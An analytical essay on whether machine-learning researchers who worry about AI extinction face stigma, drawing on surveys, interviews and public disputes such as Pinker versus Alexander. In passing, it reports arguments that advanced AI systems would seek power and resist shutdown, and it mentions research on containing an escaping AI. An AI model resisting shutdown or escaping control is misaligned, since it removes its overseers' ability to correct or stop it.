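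Researchers can distinguish stigma from disagreement on average by giving many evaluators the same case with different labels. They can't do this for a single hiring decision, because nobody can run the decision again. Link and Phelan describe a 1987 experiment that used this method to study mental illness. The experimenters described a person to participants, randomly calling the person a former mental patient in half of the descriptions and a former back-pain patient in the other half. They also asked participants how dangerous they thought mental patients were. Participants who thought them dangerous tended to reject the "mental patient", but the same belief had no effect on how people treated the "back-pain patient". The label apparently led participants to apply a stereotype of mental patients to the individual.

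Someone could adapt this design to machine learning by sending professors job applications that differ only in whether the candidate has signed a statement about extinction or one about privacy. The professors would also be asked their opinion of doomers. If professors with lower opinions of doomers gave lower marks to the candidate who signed the extinction statement, but not to the other candidate, stereotyping would be the likely cause.

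### Supervisors and reviewers

Suppose a supervisor tells a student not to work on extinction risk because few universities hire people who do. If the supervisor would say the same about any other subject with few jobs, the advice doesn't show that they look down on the topic. Nor does it if their view of the job market is merely out of date. But jobs may be scarce because other departments look down on the topic. In that case the supervisor passes on a stigma without sharing it, and the effect on the student is the same. The supervisor's later behavior is better evidence of their attitude than the advice. One who still reads the drafts and writes a warm recommendation letter after the student ignores the warning was probably just worried about the student's career.

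A reviewer who calls a paper's motivation "speculative" may be describing it accurately. Yampolskiy quotes a 2015 interview in which the computer scientist Michael Littman compared work on specific safety mechanisms for AGI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars, and called the whole context "absurdly speculative". Littman objected to the timing of the research but thought it was fine to raise awareness. His objection is weaker now that researchers have capable AI agents to study, but a reviewer who repeats it today might only be out of date.

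A reviewer's objection looks more like stigma if the reviewer is stricter about extinction than about other distant possibilities. Many papers begin by suggesting that a method could one day help cure a disease, and reviewers rarely demand proof. But a double standard might come from a low opinion of the idea rather than of the people who hold it.

The test also becomes less clear when the motivation is part of the work. A paper on a faster way to search a neural network for errors would be the same without its sentence about extinction, but the value of a paper on how to contain an AI that is trying to escape depends partly on whether that could happen. Reviewers of the containment paper have to judge the threat, and some will reasonably decide that it is too remote.

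### Effective altruism after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes, including AI safety, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Universities had good reason to be careful about his money, since creditors might try to recover it. Universities could also reasonably ask what the leaders who had promoted him knew.

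A doctoral student who had attended a few effective altruist meetings would have known nothing about the accounts of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A professor who trusted the student less after FTX collapsed in November 2022 would be stigmatizing the student by association, unless the professor had some evidence about that student. No study seems to have measured how often this happened. Simply comparing careers before and after the collapse wouldn't show it, because FTX's grants disappeared at the same time and some researchers would have lost work for that reason alone.

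### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The man suspected of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in April 2026 had said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. He had also joined the online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, a debate on his own programme, Shapira says the man posted about 30 messages there. He says that when the man hinted at taking matters into his own hands, other members told him "that's not what we do". Shapira belongs to PauseAI, so he has an interest in this account. He says people like him spent the week after the attack answering accusations that they had called for violence.

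His guest, the investor Steven Balik, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" because Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* mentioned airstrikes. Yudkowsky argued there that governments should enforce an international ban on the largest AI training runs, if necessary by bombing a data centre that broke it. People who call that proposal reckless are criticising something Yudkowsky wrote. It is stigma by association to hold the proposal against a student who has never suggested bombing anything.

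In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect the end of the world will accept more extreme actions to prevent it. She asks the heads of AI companies to avoid "doomerism" while remaining open about the risks. She also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. The group's leader came out of the rationalist community, but she adds that the leader doesn't represent it. Her argument is about the effects of public language, so a researcher can disagree with it without having been insulted. Concluding from the article that a colleague who is concerned about extinction might be dangerous would go well beyond what she wrote.

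### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about when criticism of an idea becomes an attack on people. They had disagreed before on friendlier terms, in an ordinary dispute about evidence. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled emails from 2022 in which Pinker and others were more impressed by the language model GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

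Pinker's tone was harsher by the following March. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that discussions of AI's threat to humanity ignored evolutionary biology, psychology and "real AI", and piled one doubtful assumption on another. Those are criticisms of an argument. But he also wrote that the people involved shared a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The words in brackets are about who is making the argument, and don't weaken the argument itself.

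In a post on X on 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, saying Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He accused Pinker of making or helping to spread claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and apologised for any accidental offence. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, but said he had never called Alexander names and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

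Pinker is right about that distinction, and by that standard he can call a scenario "preposterous." But this doesn't fully address Alexander's complaint, which was about remarks on a group and about other people's posts that Pinker had shared. If Pinker did share claims about maleness and lifestyles, he was passing on reasons to distrust people regardless of their arguments, even if he was always polite to Alexander.

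In reply, Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He openly made a personal attack of his own, promising to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honour afterwards. The exchange also included substantial arguments. Pinker had objected that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow indefinitely, and Alexander cited research in which one general factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. Pinker wrote again in November, in an article that takes 52 minutes to read.

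Few stigmatised people receive that much attention from a famous opponent. By Link and Phelan's definition, Pinker lacked the power to stigmatise Alexander, who has a large audience, doesn't depend on Pinker for a job, and could insult him in return. The exchange could still affect other people, because a professor who reads that doomers are paranoid may remember it when a student brings up the subject.

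### The case for discounting bad ideas

Someone could accept that researchers lose respect for worrying about extinction and argue that they should. Scientists don't have time to examine every claim, so they rely on reputation to decide which ones to consider. An astronomy department can take a candidate's belief in astrology into account, because it is evidence of poor judgement about the stars. The candidate would do better without the label "astrologer", so the counterfactual test detects a penalty, but most people would consider it fair. If worrying about extinction is equally unreasonable, the penalty for doomers is fair too.

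The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended this kind of authority although he had suffered from it. During the First World War he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Einstein and other leading scientists rejected it, and the field took decades to recognise that it was largely right. In a 1963 article in *Science*, Polanyi argued that scientists must enforce some shared view of what is plausible, because worthless work would otherwise overwhelm them. He accepted that they would sometimes suppress a good idea.

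People can also fairly lose standing for bad predictions. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone, and Pinker pointed out that 2027, which its authors had considered the most likely single year, was only six weeks away. If the year passes uneventfully, it will be reasonable to trust their forecasts less, though they did say that AI could well take longer. Alexander accused Pinker of doubting at each stage that language models would get much better. Both men judged a person's reliability by his record, which is very different from judging it by his sex or his friends.

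The comparison with astrology fails because astronomers have tested astrology and found no evidence for it, whereas philosophers and computer scientists still dispute the argument that AI poses an extinction risk. Many AI professors found that argument convincing enough to sign the 2023 statement, but most of the academics in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. They may have had other reasons for doubt, but someone who has never examined an argument can't claim to think less of its supporters for reasoning badly.

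Even when it is fair to trust a researcher's judgment less because of a belief, that should count against them only where the belief is relevant. A committee choosing someone to lead a programme on the long-term risks of AI has to consider whether the candidate's views on extinction are sensible, but a committee hiring an optimisation lecturer has much less reason to care.

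## What researchers say happened to them

In *Facing AI extinction*, a short *New Scientist* article from April 2023, David Krueger asked why so many AI researchers dismiss the possibility that the technology could kill everyone. He was then an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge and had spent ten years in the field. He opened with a recent White House briefing where the press secretary couldn't help laughing when someone asked whether it was crazy to worry about this.

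Krueger thinks the main reasons for the dismissal are "cultural and historical". AI had gone through several rounds of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they managed to replicate human intelligence and worked on narrower goals, such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the danger again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments. He added that people also dismiss the concern because no safe experiment could settle whether an AI system would kill everyone.

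Field's survey supports Krueger's claim about ignorance. The rest of Krueger's explanation is harder to check, and neither it nor Gebru and Torres's history of concern about extinction can settle whether AI is dangerous. Krueger reports, as an insider, that colleagues answered an argument by disparaging the people who made it. But those people were outsiders, so his article is better evidence of how the field treated people like Bostrom than of how it treated its own students.

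He also describes a reason for keeping quiet other than fear. Before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about it. A newcomer who thinks this way defers to the experts without being mocked or threatened.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has a milder explanation for the field's neglect of AI safety. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR more than five years after the 2020 edition of his textbook, he said that computer science is young and that its researchers had concentrated on making useful programs and wrongly assumed that something on a screen couldn't physically endanger anyone. When the interviewer asked whether he regretted not having built safety and ethics into the book by 2010, Russell suggested an earlier date,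 1994. If even Russell gave safety too little space for years, its absence from a course or seminar is poor evidence of hostility.

### Gates's interviews with 86 researchers

Vael Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 machine-learning researchers in February and early March 2022. Gates recruited them by emailing people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. The emails did not mention risks from advanced AI, so the people who replied weren't choosing to talk about that subject. Most were men, and most were doctoral students in their fifth or sixth year in the United States or Europe. Students at that stage are about to look for jobs, so they have particular reason to care about their reputations.

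Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked interviewees what excited and worried them about AI, and when it might be able to do a chief executive's job. Gates then argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intend, which is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Many interviewees accepted the first argument, partly because current systems already have the problem. They were much less willing to accept the second, and some replied that people would be able to physically stop the AI or that designers wouldn't build systems that way.

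About 76 percent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only about 39 percent had heard of AI alignment, and Gates doubted that all of them could define it. Some knew of alignment only from Twitter or a colleague who worked on it. Interviewees often complained about the public's picture of AI, which they thought came from the *Terminator* films. This irritation could easily affect how they see a colleague who brings up extinction, since that person may remind them of the films even when making a different argument.

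Gates asked interviewees what opinions their colleagues would have about AI policy, and how the interviewees would like to change their colleagues' perceptions of AI. Gates's talk on the interim results does not include the answers or any findings about reputation. The questions also weren't designed to measure stigma. A student can know that most people in the laboratory think AI takeover is silly without knowing how they would treat someone who disagreed.

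When Gates asked people whether they would work on long-term safety, one said they had tried it and found it rather depressing because they hadn't found other people working on it. That could happen in any small field, and Gates does not mention anyone being unkind. Other interviewees said they would consider the work but needed to learn more, or needed a specific problem or an incentive. Some wanted to see examples in current systems first, and most weren't very interested in changing fields, which takes a lot of effort. All these reasons would keep researchers out of AI safety even if everybody respected it.

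Gates's interviews often became debates in which Gates answered the interviewees' objections, and Gates thinks there is a good chance of dying early because of AGI. Interviewees may have softened their opinion of doomers when speaking to someone who seemed to be one. When Gates presented the same arguments at a Stanford seminar, the audience agreed more readily than the interviewees had, perhaps because people who attend a talk about AI risk are already interested in it.

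### Prominent doomers in 2025

In December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published interviews with some of the best-known people who worry about AI. The interviewer, who reprinted the introduction in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, had spoken to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. The interviewer noted that many people with such views would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety than doomsayers.

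The interviewees were mostly frustrated with politicians. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that August, David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent a harmful distraction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, described their posts as "deranged and/or dishonest". The officials had far more influence over policy than Kokotajlo did, but they had no control over his academic career.

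According to the interviewer, critics also "routinely mock" doomers for predicting that AGI is imminent. Some doomers have predicted roughly that, so they can't complain if people tease them when it fails to arrive. But Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Toner argued that even a possibility of AGI within 30 years would justify having many people work on safety. Someone who mocks Russell for a forecast he never made has assumed that all doomers think alike, which Link and Phelan would call stereotyping.

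Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, told the interviewer that the biggest recent change was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were now calling AI dangerous. His example was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Hinton was pleased, but his remark implies that people had found earlier critics easy to dismiss and listened only when somebody with more status spoke, and a doctoral student who makes the same argument is still easy to dismiss.

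According to Prospect, Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Leaving was a sacrifice of a sort, but employees of any large company have to be careful about criticising its products, so his departure isn't evidence that other scientists would have shunned him. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year.

### Public attacks by senior scientists

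Some senior scientists have attacked doomers on the record, so the evidence for these attacks doesn't depend on the targets' memories. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* collected examples in November 2023. Andrew Ng said that fears of destruction had led to the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI work. LeCun accused Max Tegmark, an MIT physics professor who had helped organise that year's pause letter, of risking catastrophe by holding back progress and of exploiting "preposterous" concerns.

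Ng insulted a policy, which is ordinary in political argument. LeCun's remark was more personal, since it implied that Tegmark was using people's fears. But Tegmark has a secure job and a public platform, and could reply.

Michael I. Jordan, one of the most influential researchers in machine learning, has been harsh about younger doomers. He is 70, a professor emeritus at Berkeley, and now works at Inria, France's national computing research institute, in Paris. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) interviewed him for the newspaper *Libération* in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and asked whether Coxon's fear of extinction reflected a real concern among young researchers.

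"Not among researchers," Jordan replied. He said the concern came from young people at AI companies, many of whom had studied philosophy or the humanities, did no engineering, and had never worked anywhere that develops real products with discipline. He called them "naive". In his view, they know that resigning will attract attention, they feel virtuous doing it, and they already have their stock options.

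Jordan was more willing to discuss arguments when Cerf asked about Hinton. He said Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain functions, that they can reproduce it in silicon, and that many copies pooling what they learn would become superintelligent. Jordan found none of these steps credible. But he also complained that Hinton had never created a company that served real people. He called Bengio "a little different", because Bengio takes action and works directly on safety.

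Jordan therefore rebutted Hinton, the Nobel laureate, as well as complaining about his career, but he attributed the young employees' beliefs to their age, education and vanity. Their arguments may be no better than Hinton's, but Jordan gave readers reasons to ignore them without hearing any. His description also fits Coxon badly, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. If Jordan meant that no real researchers worry about extinction, he was wrong, because the professors who signed the 2023 statement do. Neither the interview nor LeCun's insults can show how either man would treat his own students.

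In late November The Decoder published a German article about another such attack, or possibly the same one. The headline, listed in ai-monitor's *#keepcalm #doomster* (2026), describes an unnamed renowned computer scientist who has nothing good to say about AI doomers and naive junior researchers. He could plausibly be Jordan, who had also used the word "naive" seven weeks earlier, but Jordan had specifically said that the naive people weren't researchers.

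Strangers online treated Coxon more harshly than Jordan did. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that people, apparently on the political right, were trying to "assassinate Coxon's character". He had seen lies about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence, and a description of him as an entry-level employee, which Marcus thought absurd. Marcus considers the prediction of extinction by 2030 a fantasy, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate in Coxon's favour. However, the abuse he describes was political, and Coxon worked in industry.

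### "Doomer" as a slur in Silicon Valley

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers AI industry subcultures, thinks accelerationists have turned "doomer" into "this slur almost". She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that they use it for people who want to slow down or regulate technology, implying that such people are passive pessimists who would have stayed on the farm as peasants and never allowed the Industrial Revolution. The written summary of the interview calls it the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Status goes instead to founders of deliberately alarming companies such as Mechanize and Cluely, whose slogans are about automating all human labour or cheating on everything.

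Sun worries most about the effect on young people. Few people have the skills to build advanced AI, so it matters a great deal whether they work on making it safer or more powerful. If caution seems "doomery", she argues, impressionable people will avoid a field they would otherwise have entered. She also called "doomer" an extremely effective insult in Washington's policy debates. According to the summary, technical safety research seems better protected, partly because prominent scientists such as Hinton have raised the alarm.

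In Sun's account, a doomer is timid and opposed to progress. Academics may look down on doomers for a different reason. The researchers Krueger describes thought that people who worried about extinction were ignorant and had confused science fiction with science. A safety researcher might overcome this objection by publishing careful experiments, but these wouldn't impress someone who thinks that only builders deserve respect.

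Sun bases her account on many conversations, most of them off the record, so nobody else can check how typical they are. One of her anecdotes shows that the setting matters. At a conference workshop, a man complained to her that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, while he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. His view was unpopular at that event, where most people seem to have been worried about extinction.

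### How much the testimony can prove

Eminent people are the most likely to speak publicly about extinction and have the least to lose by it. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, Shapira interviewed Moshe Vardi, who signed the 2023 statement after more than four decades of research. Signing could hardly have threatened Vardi's career, because he holds a rank at Rice University that lets him teach in any department and he ran the flagship publication of computing's main professional society for a decade.

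The success of Vardi, Hinton and Russell, who have held or supported this concern, is weak evidence against a stigma. All three were famous before they took a public position on extinction, so their careers don't show how the concern affects researchers who are still unknown. Krueger is better evidence, because he knew the argument before his academic career began and still got a post at Cambridge. But his case can't show how many others failed, or whether he would have done even better without the concern.

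Researchers who left the field are mostly missing from this testimony. A student who quit a doctorate because of a contemptuous supervisor has little reason to write about it years later, and might need the supervisor's reference. People with a grievance are also more likely to publish than people whose colleagues heard their views on extinction and went on treating them normally. These gaps bias the testimony in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

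Researchers know whether somebody laughed at them, but they usually can't know why a committee rejected them or what a confidential letter contained. First-person testimony is therefore much better evidence of ridicule than of damage to a career. Most of the accounts here describe something other than the speaker's own experience. Krueger describes his profession, Sun describes an industry, and Marcus describes attacks on Coxon. Junior academics' first-person accounts of specific, dated incidents are hard to find, and so are accounts of supervisors warning students away from the subject.

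Memory can also distort these accounts. Krueger was writing in 2023 about attitudes he first met around 2012, after progress in AI had made his concern look more reasonable. A person who feels vindicated may remember a colleague's mild lack of interest as contempt. Documents from the time help check such memories. The AAAI panel's 2009 report confirms that leading researchers dismissed the idea, but not that they were rude to anyone who held it.

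Other researchers have similar complaints. People who worked on deep learning while it was marginal could also describe sceptical colleagues, and critics of the worry about extinction, such as Bender, feel ignored too. When a student who worries about extinction describes a hostile question or a bored supervisor, students working on other unfashionable topics may have had the same experience.

Researchers could deal with several of these problems by interviewing everyone who began a machine-learning doctorate at a few universities in the same year, including those who left. They would ask each person about specific events, such as jokes, advice to change topic and withdrawn offers of help, before asking about extinction. They could then compare students who had voiced concern about extinction with students who had other unusual interests. Gates's recruitment emails, which didn't reveal the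 study's subject, would be a good model.

Accounts of the years before 2023 may also be out of date. No leader from Meta signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by citing Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. A student who mentions extinction today can point to a senator and a Nobel laureate, so the idea is much less likely to seem merely odd.

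But the concern may have irritated its opponents more as it became more respectable. According to TheWrap, prominent researchers began to push back hard when doomers began to influence the field's future. Jordan told Cerf that it was fine for people to talk about superintelligence behind the scenes, as science fiction, but that it became "very, very harmful" once it dominated public debate. Colleagues might have thought a worried student eccentric in 2013, but in 2026 they have more reason to mind, because they might think the student is helping AI companies to advertise or helping politicians to restrict research.

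## Keeping views private, and misjudging what colleagues think

Most claims that researchers hide concern about extinction are secondhand. Dan Hendrycks told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. He added that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of doomers. Neither his account nor Jasmine Sun's worry about young people avoiding "doomery" work comes from a junior academic who hid a view. Hendrycks was describing industry leaders, and Sun was making a prediction about careers.

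Krueger's article is closer to first-hand evidence because he wrote about his own early years. He describes deferring to experts, but doesn't say that he hid an opinion out of fear.

First-hand reports would be rare even if many people hid their views. A student can't publish an account of hiding a belief without revealing it, and by the time that is safe, the student may have tenure or a different career. Anonymous surveys are better at finding hidden opinions, provided they ask the right question.

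### Silence, pretence and misjudgement

Self-silencing means withholding a view because one expects a penalty for stating it. Felt stigma is the expectation itself, and self-silencing is one possible response to it. Most silence has more ordinary causes. For example, a student who never mentions extinction in a seminar on image compression probably has no reason to bring it up.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. A worried student goes beyond silence and falsifies her preferences when she laughs along at a joke about doomers, or tells her supervisor that she finds the whole subject silly. In Kuran's account, people weigh the effect their words might have on the outcome, how others will treat them, and the satisfaction of being honest. One student can hardly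 change what a whole field believes, so she mainly weighs her reputation against her wish to be honest. Her pretence misleads others more than silence would, because a colleague who secretly agrees with her will count her as an opponent.

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster and political scientist, proposed the "spiral of silence" in 1974. She thought people fear isolation and constantly estimate which opinions are gaining ground, so those who believe their side is losing speak less. This makes their side look smaller, and more of its supporters stop speaking. She tested this by asking people whether they would discuss a subject with a stranger on a long train journey. The effect seems to be real but weak. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how much support people thought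 their opinion had and how willing they were to express it.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members think. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought the typical student was more comfortable with campus drinking than they were. Self-silencing can cause this kind of mistake, but so can a few loud people or a habit of talking mainly to one's friends. People can also silence themselves even when they judge their colleagues' views correctly. A student may know how many colleagues agree with her but keep quiet because the head of department disagrees.

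### A department of 20

In a hypothetical department of 20 researchers, eight are concerned about extinction. Each of the eight will say so only if they believe at least 30 percent of the department agrees, but each believes 10 percent does, so nobody speaks. The true share is 40 percent, and all eight would speak if they knew it.

A visitor would see the same thing in a department where nobody was concerned. The table adds two more departments to show how much depends on things the visitor can't see.

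| Researchers concerned | What they believe the share is | Share they need before speaking | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 10 percent | 30 percent | Nobody |
| None | Any figure | Any figure | Nobody |
| 8 of 20 | 40 percent, correctly | 50 percent | Nobody |
| 8 of 20 | 40 percent, correctly | 30 percent | All eight |

The first three departments were all certain to be silent, so their silence gives the visitor no reason to favour one explanation over another. An advocate who takes it as proof of fear and a sceptic who takes it as proof that nobody is worried are making the same mistake. Correcting people's beliefs about their colleagues would help only in the first department. In the third, the eight researchers already know what their colleagues think and want a majority behind them before they speak.

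Kuran was particularly interested in how suddenly such a silence can end. Suppose four of the eight researchers need support of 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent before they speak, and the other four need 30 percent. Everyone starts by guessing that support is 10 percent, and each person who speaks raises everyone's guess by five points, since one person is 5 percent of the department. The researcher who needs 10 percent speaks, which raises the guess to 15 percent, so the next one speaks too. After four people have spoken, the guess reaches 30 percent and the remaining four join in. But if the second researcher had needed 20 percent instead of 15, the process would have stopped after one person. Eight researchers would have spoken in the first department and one in the second, although private opinions in the two were almost identical.

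A public statement with famous signatories could set off this process, and the Center for AI Safety's organisers hoped for roughly that when they wrote about creating common knowledge. But it might not if students reason that Hinton can safely say things they can't.

### What language researchers guessed about each other

The best evidence on whether researchers misjudge one another comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed the field in May and June 2022, partly to address the risk that early-career researchers might avoid an important topic because they wrongly thought the community didn't value it. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree. The paper reports answers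 from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of those who qualified.

One survey statement was that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the respondents who took a side, 36 percent agreed. On average, respondents had guessed that 37 percent would, according to the 2023 version of the paper by Michael and colleagues.

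On average, these researchers guessed their colleagues' views almost exactly. They were also close on a related statement, that understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks should be a significant priority for the field. 58 percent agreed with it, and the average guess was 56 percent. If many NLP researchers were privately worried about catastrophe and thought few colleagues shared their worry, the average guess should have been well below the true figure.

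The survey could detect misjudgments of colleagues' views, since it found several. Only 17 percent of respondents thought that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but the average guess was 47 percent. Sixty-seven percent thought that most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, but the average guess was 48 percent. Michael and colleagues suggest that people with low opinions of the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public, or that colleagues may think the vocal critics less representative than they are. This underestimate is much closer to what one would expect from a hidden opinion, but it concerns the quality of research rather than catastrophic risk from AI.

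The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong. If half the respondents had guessed 10 percent and the other half 64, the average would have been 37, and the first half would have felt very isolated. Respondents chose among five ranges, such as 20 to 40 percent, so their guesses were rough. Across the whole survey, those who said they were slightly confident in their guesses were the most accurate, but even they were off by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those who said they were completely confident were the least accurate, with an average error of 20.9 points. Each researcher decides whether to speak based on their own guess, so someone who thinks that one colleague in ten agrees isn't helped by another person's belief that most do.

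Michael and colleagues also point out that people who don't know an answer tend to guess near the middle, which would pull low guesses up towards 50 percent. Some respondents may therefore have had a lower figure in mind than the one they gave, and the close match between 36 and 37 may be partly luck.

The 36 percent who agreed were also not necessarily doomers, because they only had to find a catastrophe plausible. A person can do that while thinking it very unlikely and doing nothing about it. Agreement was higher among women, at 46 percent, and among people who identified as part of an underrepresented minority, at 53 percent. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may have been thinking of the disproportionate harm that technology already does to them, a concern closer to those of AI ethics than to fear of a machine takeover. Some respondents objected that the comparison to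 nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, since people choose the data, the design and the uses.

Michael and colleagues' respondents were mostly in the United States, and they most often heard about the survey through Twitter. People who follow arguments about AI online may know their colleagues' opinions unusually well or have a distorted picture of them. The survey also covered only one branch of the field and took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so we can't assume that roboticists in 2026 would guess their colleagues' views as accurately.

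Respondents who correctly estimated how many colleagues agreed with them could misjudge how the others would react. A student who knows that a third of her field finds catastrophe plausible may still expect the other two-thirds to laugh at her. Michael and colleagues asked what people believed, but not what would happen to someone who said it aloud.

### One greatest worry, or a probability

Other surveys seem to contradict each other about how many AI researchers are worried. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey in which only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk. In surveys by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, about half of researchers gave extinction or something similarly bad a chance of at least 5 percent.

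In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They emailed 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, just over three-quarters of them from people who worked in universities or research organisations. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

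That figure depends partly on how the answers were sorted. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam explains that she did most of the coding and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She adds that a larger group of respondents (4.0 percent) worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Smaller categories covered advanced AI in general, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. These four categories and the one behind the original figure add up to 12 percent. The true share of people worried about a catastrophe must be lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some answers were about something milder.

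Even 12 percent would be a minority, but the question makes every worry look rare because it asks what worries researchers most. Bias was the top worry for 4.5 percent, privacy for 4.0 percent and environmental harm for 1.3 percent. It would be wrong to conclude that 95 percent of AI researchers don't care about bias. Karanam's subtitle on whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the question allows. The survey does show that few researchers consider extinction the most worrying thing about AI, contrary to the impression news reports give.

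AI Impacts instead asks AI researchers to estimate probabilities. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, writes in its *FAQ* that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues responded. Half of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

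The two surveys' results fit together quite well if many researchers think extinction is possible but few put it first. Imagine a researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly flood elections with false stories and has a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity. She would tell the London team that misinformation worries her most, and she would give AI Impacts a 5 percent chance of extinction. If every AI researcher were like her, nobody in the London survey would name existential risk as their main worry, and the median in the AI Impacts survey would be 5 percent.

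O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper objection to the AI Impacts approach is that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as experts with privileged access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. This is a fair criticism of using the median as an estimate of the risk, because knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify anyone to forecast the fate of humanity. But the median is still useful for finding out what researchers believe, whether or not they have good grounds for it.

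Neither survey measures whether researchers hide their views from colleagues. A researcher who writes "human extinction" in a confidential form may often say the same to colleagues, or may never have told anyone. Detecting concealment would require comparing what people say in private with what the same people say to colleagues. Karanam notes that the 3 percent figure was about the same in universities and in industry. That doesn't show that the two settings are equally tolerant, since respondents in both could answer without their colleagues finding out.

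### Who answers

Critics told Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey attracts the wrong people and asks loaded questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it, because it invited speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders connected with effective altruism.

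Dietterich's refusal is a small piece of direct evidence that some sceptics decline the survey. About 20,000 people received invitations and roughly one in seven answered, so the results would exaggerate concern if sceptics refused much more often than others. The funding is a good reason to examine the wording carefully, but it isn't evidence of what the 2,778 respondents, who didn't work for AI Impacts, really think.

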